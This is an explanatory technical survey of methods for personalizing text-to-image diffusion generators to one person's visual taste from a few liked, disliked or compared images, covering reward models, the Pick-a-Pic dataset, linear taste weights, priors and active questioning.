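# Personalizing image generators to one person's taste from a few examples

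## What it means to fit an image generator to one person's taste

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Suppose two people each type "a cabin by a lake". One wants something like an old film photograph, with fog, grey-green water and a small cabin off to one side. The other wants a storybook illustration with an orange sunset and a large cabin in the middle. Neither put these details in the prompt, so the model receives the same five words from both and gives both the same kind of picture. Developers usually tune these models to please people on average, so that kind of picture will suit some users well and others badly.

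A longer prompt can convey more of a person's taste, but not all of it. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) points out that users do not state all their preferences when they prompt. Often they could not do so. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh et al., 2025) observes that people can easily say which of two images they prefer but find it hard to summarize those preferences accurately in words. Personalizing a generator to taste means inferring the unstated preferences from evidence about the person, such as a few images they liked or disliked.

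Taste here means one person's visual preferences, for instance in colour, lighting, composition or style. Researchers repeatedly ask how few examples are enough, whether a method has learned the taste itself or an incidental feature, and what happens when the taste changes. An incidental feature is a property that the liked images share but that is not why the person liked them. For example, three favourite pictures may all happen to contain water.

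### From noise to a picture

Most of the methods work on diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from random static a little at a time. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic recipe. Training starts from a real picture $x_0$. The procedure picks a step number $t$ between 1 and $T$ at random and mixes the picture with random noise $\epsilon$:

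$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is an almost clean picture and $x_T$ is almost pure static. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the added noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the squared difference between the true and predicted noise.

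Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the routine that produces the picture, draws a field of pure noise $x_T$ and then repeats one update for $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\big(x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon\big) + \sigma_t z$$

At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image as $\hat\epsilon$. The sampler subtracts a fraction $b_t$ of that estimate, rescales the result by $a_t$, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. Both $a_t$ and $b_t$ follow from the mixing schedule. With $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, they are $a_t = 1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and $b_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The last step adds no fresh noise and outputs the picture. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

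Later work changed this recipe in ways that matter for personalization. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes samplers that skip most of the steps and can leave out the fresh noise. Without fresh noise, the prompt and the starting static together determine the picture, so a method can search over different starting static to get different pictures. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers, diffusion runs on that grid, and a decoder expands the finished grid into a picture in a single pass. In one configuration that Shirvani describes, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers per cell, which leaves 48 times fewer numbers to denoise.

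Many recent models replace noise prediction with flow matching, in which the network learns a direction of travel from noise to image, but they still start from noise and work in steps. Autoregressive models, a separate family that *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) examines alongside diffusion models, generate an image one discrete piece at a time, much as a language model generates text. They have no starting noise to adjust, so some of the techniques below do not apply to them.

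### How the prompt steers the process

Nothing so far involves the prompt. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and the denoising network consults that list through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

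The queries $Q$ come from the half-denoised image, one for each location, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, one of each per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each location's query matches each token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each location then receives the average of the tokens' values under its weights. Several layers of the network do this at every denoising step. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) draws the weights as maps over the picture, which show the regions each word acts on, such as "bear" and "bird" in a prompt about both animals.

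The keys and values in the formula don't have to come from text. Rombach and colleagues also intended the mechanism for other inputs, such as bounding boxes, and a method can use it to feed in a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one user's taste. *AI-T2I* (2026) explains that newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image process image and text tokens in one joint attention computation instead of separate self-attention and cross-attention. Prompt tokens then share attention weight with image tokens instead of serving as side information. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats this change as central to how such models behave. In a model of this type, a user embedding could join the same sequence as the text and image tokens.

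Attention alone often gives the prompt less influence than users want. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way of turning that influence up:

$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy image at the current step and $c$ is the condition, in this case the prompt. The term $\epsilon_\theta(z,c)$ is the noise the network predicts when it has the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(z)$ is the noise it predicts without one. The number $w$ is the guidance strength. The sampler uses the combination $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ wherever it would otherwise have used the plain prediction. The formula is easier to read after a small rearrangement:

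$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z,c) = \epsilon_\theta(z,c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and guidance adds $w$ times this difference. At $w=0$ the model samples normally. As $w$ rises, the images match the prompt more closely and vary less. One network learns to make both predictions because the prompt is replaced with an empty token a fixed share of the time during training.

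Two variations on guidance are useful for fitting a generator to one person's taste. In the first, a designer replaces the empty prompt with a description of unwanted features, so that every step moves away from them. The second, older variation is classifier guidance, in which a separate image classifier evaluates the half-finished picture and the sampler shifts each step to raise the classifier's confidence in the wanted label. Shirvani describes a system that replaces the classifier with a measure of how well the image and caption match. A score for how much one user will like the picture could also replace the classifier.

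### Scores for what people like on average

That last idea requires a score, which a reward model can provide. A reward model is a function $r(x,c)$ that takes an image $x$ and a prompt $c$ and returns a single number for how good the image is. If it is trained on the pooled judgements of many people and its input doesn't identify the user, it is a population reward. It predicts what people in general prefer and gives the same score whoever the user is. Developers of text-to-image systems now routinely use such a model, either to tune the generator after its initial training or to select among its outputs, according to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

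The raw material is usually pairwise choices. A person looks at two images, normally made from the same prompt, and picks one. Write $x_w$ for the winner and $x_l$ for the loser. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $x_w$ to $x_l$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two images have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if $x_w$ scores one point higher, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability.

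Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)$. A choice to which the model gave an 88% chance has a loss of about 0.13, compared with about 2.1 for one to which it gave 12%, so the scores change mostly in response to confident mistakes.

A reward model fitted to a whole population can serve people with minority tastes badly. Suppose pairs of images differ only in colour, one muted and one saturated, and 60% of people always choose the muted one while 40% always choose the saturated one. The best-fitting population reward scores the muted image higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 points, which accurately describes the population's choices. But a system that generates both versions and keeps the one with the higher score will always keep the muted one, so 40% of users will get the version they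 like less on every request. A personal reward model avoids this by making the score depend on the user, so that $r(x,c)$ becomes $r_u(x,c)$ for user $u$. The formula for choice probabilities stays the same, but $r_u$ is hard to estimate when the user has made only a few choices.

Pairwise choices also depend on more than taste. Su and colleagues stress that the two images in an ordinary pair often differ at once in style, visible flaws and faithfulness to the prompt. If someone asks for one cabin and rejects a foggy picture with two, we learn very little about whether they like fog.

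### Pick-a-Pic

Much of the later work uses *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of choices people made in a web application. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user compared again, continuing until they changed the prompt. The researchers recruited unpaid users through social media, so the people judging the images were also the people who had wanted them. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, agreed to the publication of their interactions, and appear in the data under anonymized identifiers.

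Those identifiers make the collection useful for personalization because they let a researcher gather all of one person's choices. When Kirstain and colleagues wrote, the application had recorded 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users and 66,798 prompts. For their experiments, they used a filtered version with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 per user. They also released a larger second version, which they said had more than one million examples. *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts for that version. Excluding ties could explain the smaller count.

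The collection was a by-product of building a population reward. The original validation and test sets contain exactly one choice from each of their users, so they can measure average preference but can't show whether a model has learned a particular person's taste. Maerten and colleagues note that anyone who wants per-user splits has to reconstruct them afterwards. Because the winning image stays on the screen, consecutive records from one user often share an image and are not independent evidence. The images came from several generators of that period, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, at varying guidance strengths, so some choices reflect which generator worked better. Each user also mostly judged pictures of subjects they had asked for. If a user typed forty prompts about dragons, it takes some care to infer from those choices what that user would like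 in a picture of a kitchen.

### Taste is not subject

The older and more common meaning of "personalization" in image generation is teaching a model to draw one specific thing. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) start from three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog. They pair the photographs with a caption made of a rare token and the word "dog", and continue training the model's weights until the rare token produces that dog. To keep the model from forgetting other dogs, they train it at the same time on dog pictures it generated beforehand. The owner can then ask for pictures of the dog in a bucket or at the Acropolis.

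*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) achieves a similar result while keeping the model's weights frozen. Its technique, textual inversion, adds one made-up word to the vocabulary and searches for a vector to represent it. The search minimizes the usual denoising error on three to five example images, so that the model can reconstruct them from a phrase like "a photo of" followed by the new word.

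In both cases, the generator succeeds if its images resemble the photographs. When the goal is to fit someone's taste, five pictures they like are evidence of how they would want a picture of anything else to look, not a target for a sixth to resemble. Pictures they dislike are evidence too, but a method built on reconstruction can't use them.

The border is not perfectly sharp, because Gal and colleagues apply textual inversion to artistic styles as well as to objects. A style can be part of someone's taste, though a person can enjoy several styles without always wanting any one of them. Researchers also disagree about how much of a picture's content belongs to taste. Maerten and colleagues treat personalizing to taste as a matter of how an image looks, feels and is composed, not what appears in it. Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*,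 count themes and other content as part of a user's preferences and criticize earlier work for stopping at colour and style. Maerten and colleagues' narrower definition is safer for judging a generator, because the prompt already states the subject. A system that adds a user's favourite subject to an unrelated request has done something the user did not ask for, even if the user likes the result.

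### What a user can supply

A person can reveal taste in several ways, and each leaves something open.

| Signal | What the user does | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | Marks single images | How strong the reaction was, and compared with what |
| Pairwise choices | Picks the better of two images | Which difference decided it, and whether either image was any good |
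| Ratings | Places each image on a scale | Whether one person's "good" equals another's |
| Comments | Explains in words what works and what does not | Whatever is hard to put into words |
| Past prompts | Nothing beyond ordinary use | Whether the user liked what came out |

Pairwise choices usually compare two images made from the same prompt, which removes the subject from the comparison. Ratings allow many people to judge the same picture. Maerten and colleagues showed images one at a time and asked people to rate each on a slider with five marked points from "bad" to "excellent". But a strict rater and a generous one can have the same taste and give different scores. Only comments give a reason, so one remark such as "too glossy" can rule out explanations that a dozen likes would not. Past prompts take no extra effort from the user, and neither do clicks and conversations, which Mo and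 colleagues also mention. Past prompts mostly show which subjects a person asks for, and they show taste mainly when they contain style words.

### Where the signal can act

A method can apply what it has learned about a user at five places in the generator. These places differ in how much access each requires and how much each lets the method change.

The prompt is the most accessible place to personalize a generator. A program adds to or rewrites the user's words before passing them on, so "a cabin by a lake" might acquire "overcast, muted colours, wide framing". Maerten and colleagues search for wordings that score well under a personal reward model. This approach suits any generator that accepts text, including commercial ones that allow no other access, but it can only convey preferences that can be put into words the generator can follow.

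The next level down is the internal conditioning, the vectors that reach the denoising network. A method can insert a user embedding here without translating the taste into words. Dang and colleagues compute the embedding from a few of the user's choices with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and feed it to the generator through additional cross-attention layers. Those layers need training on many people's data, but only once. After that, a new user, whose data wasn't used in the training, needs only an embedding. The variations on guidance described above also act inside the denoising process and don't change the weights.

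The starting noise is a less obvious lever. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the picture is a fixed function $M(c,x_T)$ of the prompt and the initial static, so a method can look for static that leads to a picture the user will like. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, do this by gradient ascent on the personal reward:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \ell\,\nabla_{x_T}\, r_u\big(c, M(c,x_T)\big)$$

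Each round generates a picture, scores it, works out how a small change to the static would alter the score, and moves the static by a step of size $\ell$ in the direction that improves the score. The model stays frozen. Each round requires tracing the static's effect through the whole generation process, which takes time on every request and requires full access to the model.

Selecting among finished images needs no access to the generator's internals. The system generates $n$ candidates and shows the one with the highest $r_u(x_i,c)$. It can only show pictures the generator produces, which most limits people with unusual tastes. If the foggy, off-centre cabin appears in one picture out of fifty, a batch of eight will contain it only about 15% of the time.

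The last place is the weights themselves. Further training can push the generator towards pictures with a high reward, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the pictures the model makes. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution of pictures $p_\theta$ has moved from that of the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A related technique, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. Developers use both techniques to tune models to the population's taste. Either would work in principle for one person, but the operator would then need a separately trained model for every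 user, which Dang and colleagues consider impractical. Their method therefore changes the weights once, for everybody, and uses the embedding to represent each user's particular taste.

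## The theory of estimating a taste from a few choices

A personal reward model has to score any picture a user might see, but it may have only ten of that user's choices to learn from. Ten choices can't determine an arbitrary function, so researchers restrict the kind of function they consider, usually to a weighted sum.

### A taste as a list of weights

Suppose a shared program can score any image on $k$ visual dimensions, such as warmth of colour, brightness or fine detail. Write $s_j(x,c)$ for the score of image $x$, made from prompt $c$, on dimension $j$. The linear taste model is

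$$r_u(x,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_{u,j}\, s_j(x,c) = \lambda_u^{\top} s(x,c)$$

All users share the dimensions and the program that measures them, and only the $k$ weights in $\lambda_u$ differ between users. If a user's weight on warmth is 2, each extra unit of warmth adds two points to the score, while a weight of −2 subtracts two. Psychologists use the same formula. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* models a person's liking for an image as a weighted sum of its features and treats the weights as that person's taste. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does the same for written answers.

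The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into choice probabilities. For the user's $i$-th choice, let $\Delta_i$ be the winner's scores on the $k$ dimensions minus the loser's. The probability of that choice is $\sigma(\lambda_u^{\top}\Delta_i)$. If the choices are independent once we know the taste, the probability of a whole record of $m$ choices is the product

$$L(\lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(\lambda^{\top}\Delta_i)$$

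This is the likelihood, and maximum likelihood estimation looks for the weights that make it as large as possible. The calculation is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) notes for chatbot answers. The slope of the logarithm of $L$ shows how each choice affects the estimate:

$$\nabla \log L(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(1-\sigma(\lambda^{\top}\Delta_i)\big)\,\Delta_i$$

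Each choice pushes the weights towards whatever the winner had more of than the loser, and surprising choices push hardest.

### What the choices leave open

Every push in that formula is along one of the observed differences $\Delta_i$. If the number of choices $m is smaller than the number of dimensions $k$, at least $k-m$ independent directions are orthogonal to all of these differences. Moving the weights along one of them doesn't change how well they fit the recorded choices, but it does change the predictions for new pairs. With 50 dimensions and ten choices, there are at least 40 such directions.

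One such gap appears if the two images in every pair were equally glossy, because any weight on gloss then fits the record. An incidental feature can create a less obvious gap. Suppose the warmer image in each pair was also brighter, and the differences in warmth and brightness were equal. The record then fixes only the sum of the two weights. A user with +1 on warmth and +1 on brightness looks exactly like one with +3 and −1, though they would disagree about a warm, dark picture.

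The weights can also grow without limit. If the $m$ differences point in independent directions, some set of weights makes every observed winner outscore its loser. Scaling up those weights always makes every choice more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Candès and Sur (2018) describe when this happens in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. They start from an older theorem by Thomas Cover, which shows that when the numbers of dimensions and answers are both large, a linear rule can almost certainly fit purely random answers if there are more than half as many dimensions as answers. A model with 50 dimensions could therefore be expected to fit up to about 100 random choices perfectly, so a model that reproduces all of a user's past choices may still have learned nothing about the user. Candès and Sur show that if the answers do depend on the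 features, it takes even more answers per dimension to rule out a perfect fit.

### At most one bit per answer

The answers to four fixed either-or questions can come out in $2^4 = 16$ ways. Two users who give the same four answers can't be told apart, so the answers sort people into at most 16 groups. In general, telling $N$ tastes apart takes at least $\log_2 N$ answers, whatever fitting method is used.

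*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies this bound to rankings and shows how much structure can lower it. Ten pictures have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so finding the right one takes at least 22 answers. If each picture has a known place on a plane and people rank pictures by their distance from a favourite point, the formula the paper uses gives only 916 possible rankings, and the minimum falls to ten answers.

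A choice between two pictures carries at most one bit of information, and real choices carry less because people are inconsistent. If a user picks the picture they prefer only 75% of the time, each choice carries at most 0.19 bits, so it takes more than five of them to match one reliable choice.

The bound applies to telling tastes apart, which is harder than predicting choices reasonably well. A system that can't tell which of a hundred possible tastes a person has can still predict their next choice if most of those tastes would lead to the same choice.

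### Four warm pictures

Consider a user who sees four pairs of images, where the images in each pair differ only in warmth, by one unit. If the user picks the warmer image every time, the likelihood is $\sigma(\lambda)^4$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on warmth. This likelihood keeps rising as $\lambda$ grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. A model with an infinite weight would predict with certainty that this user always picks the warmer image, however slight the difference, and four choices are too few to justify that.

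The cure is a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before any choices arrive. A standard normal prior treats zero as the most likely weight and puts about two thirds of users between −1 and 1. The estimate now maximizes

$$4\log\sigma(\lambda) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $4\,(1-\sigma(\lambda)) = \lambda$, which holds at about $\lambda = 1.04$. The model then predicts that the user will pick the warmer image of a similar pair with probability 0.74. Longer unbroken runs raise the estimate slowly:

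| Warmer image picked | Maximum likelihood weight | Weight with the prior | Predicted chance of picking the warmer image next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 4 | infinite | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 2.13 | 0.89 |

With so few choices, the prior matters about as much as the data. If its standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same four choices would give a weight of 1.97 and a prediction of 0.88. Choosing the right prior requires knowing how much other people's weights vary, because the user's own choices aren't enough to determine it.

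A prior also doesn't identify the reason for a choice. Suppose the four warmer images had each been brighter by one unit too. With the same prior on both weights, the estimated weights for warmth and brightness are equal, at about 0.74 each. The model is now 81% confident about another pair of the same kind. But it gives a warm, dark picture and a cool, bright one a 50% chance each, even if the user cares only about warmth and would choose without hesitation.

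### Fewer dimensions

If 50 weights are too many to estimate, a designer can try to describe taste with fewer. PAT, a method by Bai and colleagues, starts with about 512 visual attributes from a list that Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) compiled with the help of language models in *ViPer*. It compresses these attributes into 50 dimensions before fitting any user, because hundreds of weights would overfit a short record. Compression works only if the remaining dimensions cover what people's tastes depend on. If a user cares about film grain and no dimension measures it, the system can't learn that preference from any number of choices.

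The dimensions can also come from people's choices. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn them from many people's records, then freeze them and fit only the weights for a new user. They tested this on written answers with synthetic users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length, which makes 8,192 possible users. Ten choices can separate these users into at most 1,024 groups, too few to identify each user, but the model predicted about 70% of new users' other choices after seeing ten.

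Their comparisons show that the benefit depended on knowing who made each choice when learning the features. When a model learned features from pooled data without that information, fitting personal weights to them did no better than using one reward for everybody. More flexible neural networks did poorly with ten examples, probably because they had too many parameters to fit. This supports using simple models when there are few choices from each person, but the test favoured such models because the synthetic users had linear preferences and never contradicted themselves.

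A result from Barreto and colleagues can guide how a developer collects the pooled data. They prove a bound on how far a model's error on the collected data can differ from its error on the whole population. If the number of people is fixed, the bound never falls to zero, however many choices each person makes. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a newly drawn person.

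*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) gives a reason not to take that advice literally. It studies a model in which each person has a favourite point in a $k$-dimensional space, and everyone shares an unknown rule for measuring distance in it. If each person makes $k$ or fewer comparisons, the data generally contain no information about the shared rule, even with infinitely many people, because every new person brings a new unknown favourite. The exception is when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. This result is compatible with the bound by Barreto and colleagues, which concerns average error and doesn't guarantee that the shared structure can be recovered. Together, the results favour collecting several choices from each of many people.

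### Shrinkage towards the average

Another remedy keeps all the dimensions but starts each user at the population's average taste:

$$\lambda_u = G + b_u$$

Here $G$ is the part everyone shares and $b_u$ is the user's deviation from it. The fit maximizes the log-likelihood minus a penalty $\gamma\lVert b_u\rVert^2$, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on $G$. A user with no record has $b_u = 0$ and gets the population reward. As choices accumulate, they outweigh the penalty and the estimate moves away from the average. PAT uses this split. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also separates shared from diverging preferences, in language models, but does so to study each part.

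In the warm-colour example, suppose the average user slightly prefers cool pictures, with a weight of −0.5. Before a user has made any choices, the model gives the warmer image a 38% chance of being picked. After the user picks the warmer image four times out of four, the estimated weight is about 0.77 and the chance is 68%, lower than the 74% with the prior centred on zero.

Shrinkage assumes that the average is a sensible first guess and that people's tastes vary around it by a known amount. It works badly if people fall into distinct groups, as in the earlier 60–40 split between muted and saturated colours. The estimate for every new user then starts from a mild preference that hardly anyone has. Shrinkage also distorts unusual tastes the most.

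### Mixtures of known users

A new user can also be described as a blend of people the system already knows:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j\,\lambda_j$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the weights of known or typical users, and the new user's choices determine only the $K$ coefficients $a_j$. In *LoRe* (2025), a method for language models, the coefficients can't be negative and must add up to one. Among image methods, *PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, combines a set of base user types, and *Premier* (2026) combines the embeddings of users from its training data.

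Suppose the system has two types, one with a weight of +2 on warmth and the other with −2. If a user makes four warm choices out of four, the best blend under LoRe's restriction is entirely the first type. The estimated weight therefore stays finite, at 2, and the predicted chance of another warm choice is 88%. A mixture also works better than an average when users fall into distinct camps, because a few choices can move a user's estimate all the way into one camp.

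Blending assumes that the pool already covers people like the new user. Someone who likes warmth more strongly than both known types can't get a weight above 2, and if nobody in the pool cares about film grain, no blend of them can represent a taste for it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) proves a general version of this for its own model of the problem, in which efficient learning is possible if and only if users are diverse enough in the ways that affect decisions. A larger pool brings back the original difficulty, because the choices can't determine the coefficients when there are more base types than choices.

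### Choosing the next question

The questions so far have been fixed in advance, but a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes learn faster. Suppose a user has a favourite level of warmth and always picks the image closer to it. Each choice between two images then shows which side of their midpoint the favourite is on. Four fixed comparisons have four midpoints, which divide the scale into only five segments. A system that chooses each comparison after the previous answer can halve the remaining range every time and distinguish 16 segments, the most that four answers allow.

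Jamieson and Nowak prove that skipping comparisons whose outcomes can be inferred from earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed to find a user's exact ranking. For $n$ pictures with known positions in $d$ dimensions, the number needed is proportional to $d \log n$ on average. Choosing pairs at random requires comparing almost all of them, and 100 pictures have 4,950 pairs. But this result assumes perfectly consistent answers, and an exact ranking requires settling every near-tie, which is more detail than an image generator needs.

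With inconsistent answers, the information in one comparison is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user picks the first image. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the choice is a toss-up and about 0.05 when one image has a 95% chance. A toss-up between two nearly identical images is still useless, because $\Delta$ is close to zero. The best pairs differ a lot, in ways that balance out under the current estimate, such as a warm, plain picture against a cool, detailed one.

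Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, calculate how many answers a logistic regression model saves by asking about the cases it is most uncertain about. Let $e$ be the share of answers that even the best linear model gets wrong. Under their simplest assumptions and with plenty of data, random questioning needs between $1/(4e)$ and $1/(2e)$ times as many answers as uncertainty sampling. At 5% error, that is 5 to 10 times as many. At 25%, it is at most twice as many, and uncertainty sampling may save nothing. Bai and colleagues correctly predict about 77% of real users' held-out choices. If we take the remaining 23% as $e$, random questioning would need only 1.1 to 2.2 times as many answers. This estimate is rough because more data might remove some of those errors. Mussmann and Liang's experiments also started with 100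 randomly chosen examples, which is more than most users of an image generator would be willing to label.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2025) describes a way to plan informative questions for text-to-image users before any answers arrive. Since the user's taste is still unknown, the method treats all the images in a question as equally likely to be chosen. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini simulated users with ten different styles and chose among four images at a time. The fitted model correctly predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Random questions did worse when there were few recorded choices, but even the shortest record held 60, and no human users took part. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) likewise notes that methods which pick the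 question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty often need many queries in practice.

### What a comment adds

Asking for a different kind of answer may help more than asking a better either-or question. Salehi and colleagues imagine someone who likes cool colours and realistic art but dislikes warm colours and pixel art. Shown pixel art in cool colours, this person has to like or dislike the whole picture. A pairwise choice has the same problem. If the person picks a warm, realistic picture over the cool pixel art, they do so because the style outweighed the colours, but a model might infer that they dislike cool colours.

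The comment "lovely blues, but I hate the blocky pixels" identifies two attributes out of the hundreds that might have mattered, and shows whether the person likes or dislikes each. If every pair from 500 attributes were equally likely to come up, and each attribute were equally likely to be liked or disliked, such a comment would convey almost 19 bits, compared with at most one for a choice between two images. Salehi and colleagues say that comments on as few as eight images are enough if they cover most of what matters to the person.

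This advantage depends on people knowing their own reasons and being able to express them. A sincere but mistaken explanation would mislead a system that relies on it, and a language model may also misread a correct one. The system can use a comment to infer which dimensions might matter, then use later choices to check whether they do.

### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

The linear model assumes that if some warmth is good, more is always better. Many people presumably like moderately warm pictures and dislike orange ones. The favourite-point model that Wang and colleagues use allows for this, because the score falls as a picture moves away from the favourite in either direction. With one dimension and a favourite level $f$, the score is

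$$-(s-f)^2 = 2fs - s^2 - f^2$$

The last term is the same for every picture and cancels in comparisons. The other terms form a weighted sum of $s$ and $s^2$, so a linear model can represent a favourite level if it includes squared dimensions. Leaving them out may do little harm when a system predicts choices between ordinary pictures. It is riskier when a system searches for the image with the highest score, because without a squared term, a positive weight on warmth means a warmer picture always scores higher.

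A more serious failure occurs when a preference depends on the image's subject. Suppose a user likes warm landscapes and cool portraits, and makes four choices of each kind. The landscape choices raise the weight on warmth and the portrait choices lower it by the same amount, so the estimate is exactly zero. The model then gives every such choice a 50% chance, even though the subject makes this user's choices perfectly predictable. More choices in the same proportion reduce the model's uncertainty about the weight, but the estimate stays wrong.

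*Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* (Oren, Sela and colleagues, 2020) measured how image features relate to liking for abstract fractal art, snacks and faces, with 1,014 participants. A higher hue value, which roughly means a shift from red towards blue, went with higher ratings for fractals and lower ratings for snacks. This held in the laboratory, online and in a preregistered replication. In choices between two images, people favoured sharper fractals but less sharp faces. These are group averages, so they don't show that any one person's taste reverses. The colour of a snack is also a clue to how it will taste, which is not true of the colours in a landscape.

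Studies of colour alone disagree on whether preferences carry over from one object to another. In *Most and Least Preferred Colours Differ According to Object Context*, people's general favourites did not carry over to walls or T-shirts. Yellow was most often people's least favourite hue, yet many chose it for a wall. *Clothing Aesthetics* reviews conflicting findings, including work that found colour preferences largely similar across objects.

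A designer can allow for such reversals by giving each user separate weights for each kind of subject. With 50 dimensions and ten kinds of subject, each user would have 500 weights, about as many as PAT's compression was meant to avoid. Shrinkage can reduce the number of choices needed to estimate them by pulling a user's weights for portraits towards that user's weights for everything else. The model would then treat portraits like landscapes until the user had made several choices about portraits.

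## Tests with simulated users and machine judges

A simulated user is a program that gives feedback on images in place of a person. The researcher sets the program's taste, and so can check a method's estimate against the true weights. That isn't possible with a real person, because the only evidence of their weights is more of their choices. Simulated feedback is also nearly free, so a program can compare a million pairs of images. The researcher can also test two methods on it from exactly the same starting point, whereas a person who has tried one method brings that experience to the next.

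The simplest simulated user is a scoring function that always picks the image with the higher score. A slightly richer one has a hidden target picture and picks whichever image is closer to it. Many recent studies instead give a language model a written description of an invented person. In *PreferenceScene* (2026), a study of indoor scene design, a vision-language model receives a persona, a description of that person's taste, and two renderings of a room. It returns a few sentences of feedback and a score from 1 to 10. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) compares methods across 10,000 personas. According to Maerten and colleagues, most work on personalizing image generators to taste has relied on synthetic personas to show that its methods work.

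A machine judge is a vision-language model that receives evidence about a user, often a real one, and decides which of two finished images would suit that user better. Researchers can train a generator on real people's choices without asking anyone whether the resulting images are good.

### FABRIC

In 2023, someone who disliked a generated picture usually reworded the prompt and tried again. *FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) lets the user mark pictures as liked or disliked instead, and leaves the generator's weights frozen. The method uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, but *FABRIC* remains one of the clearest examples of how a few images can steer a generator directly.

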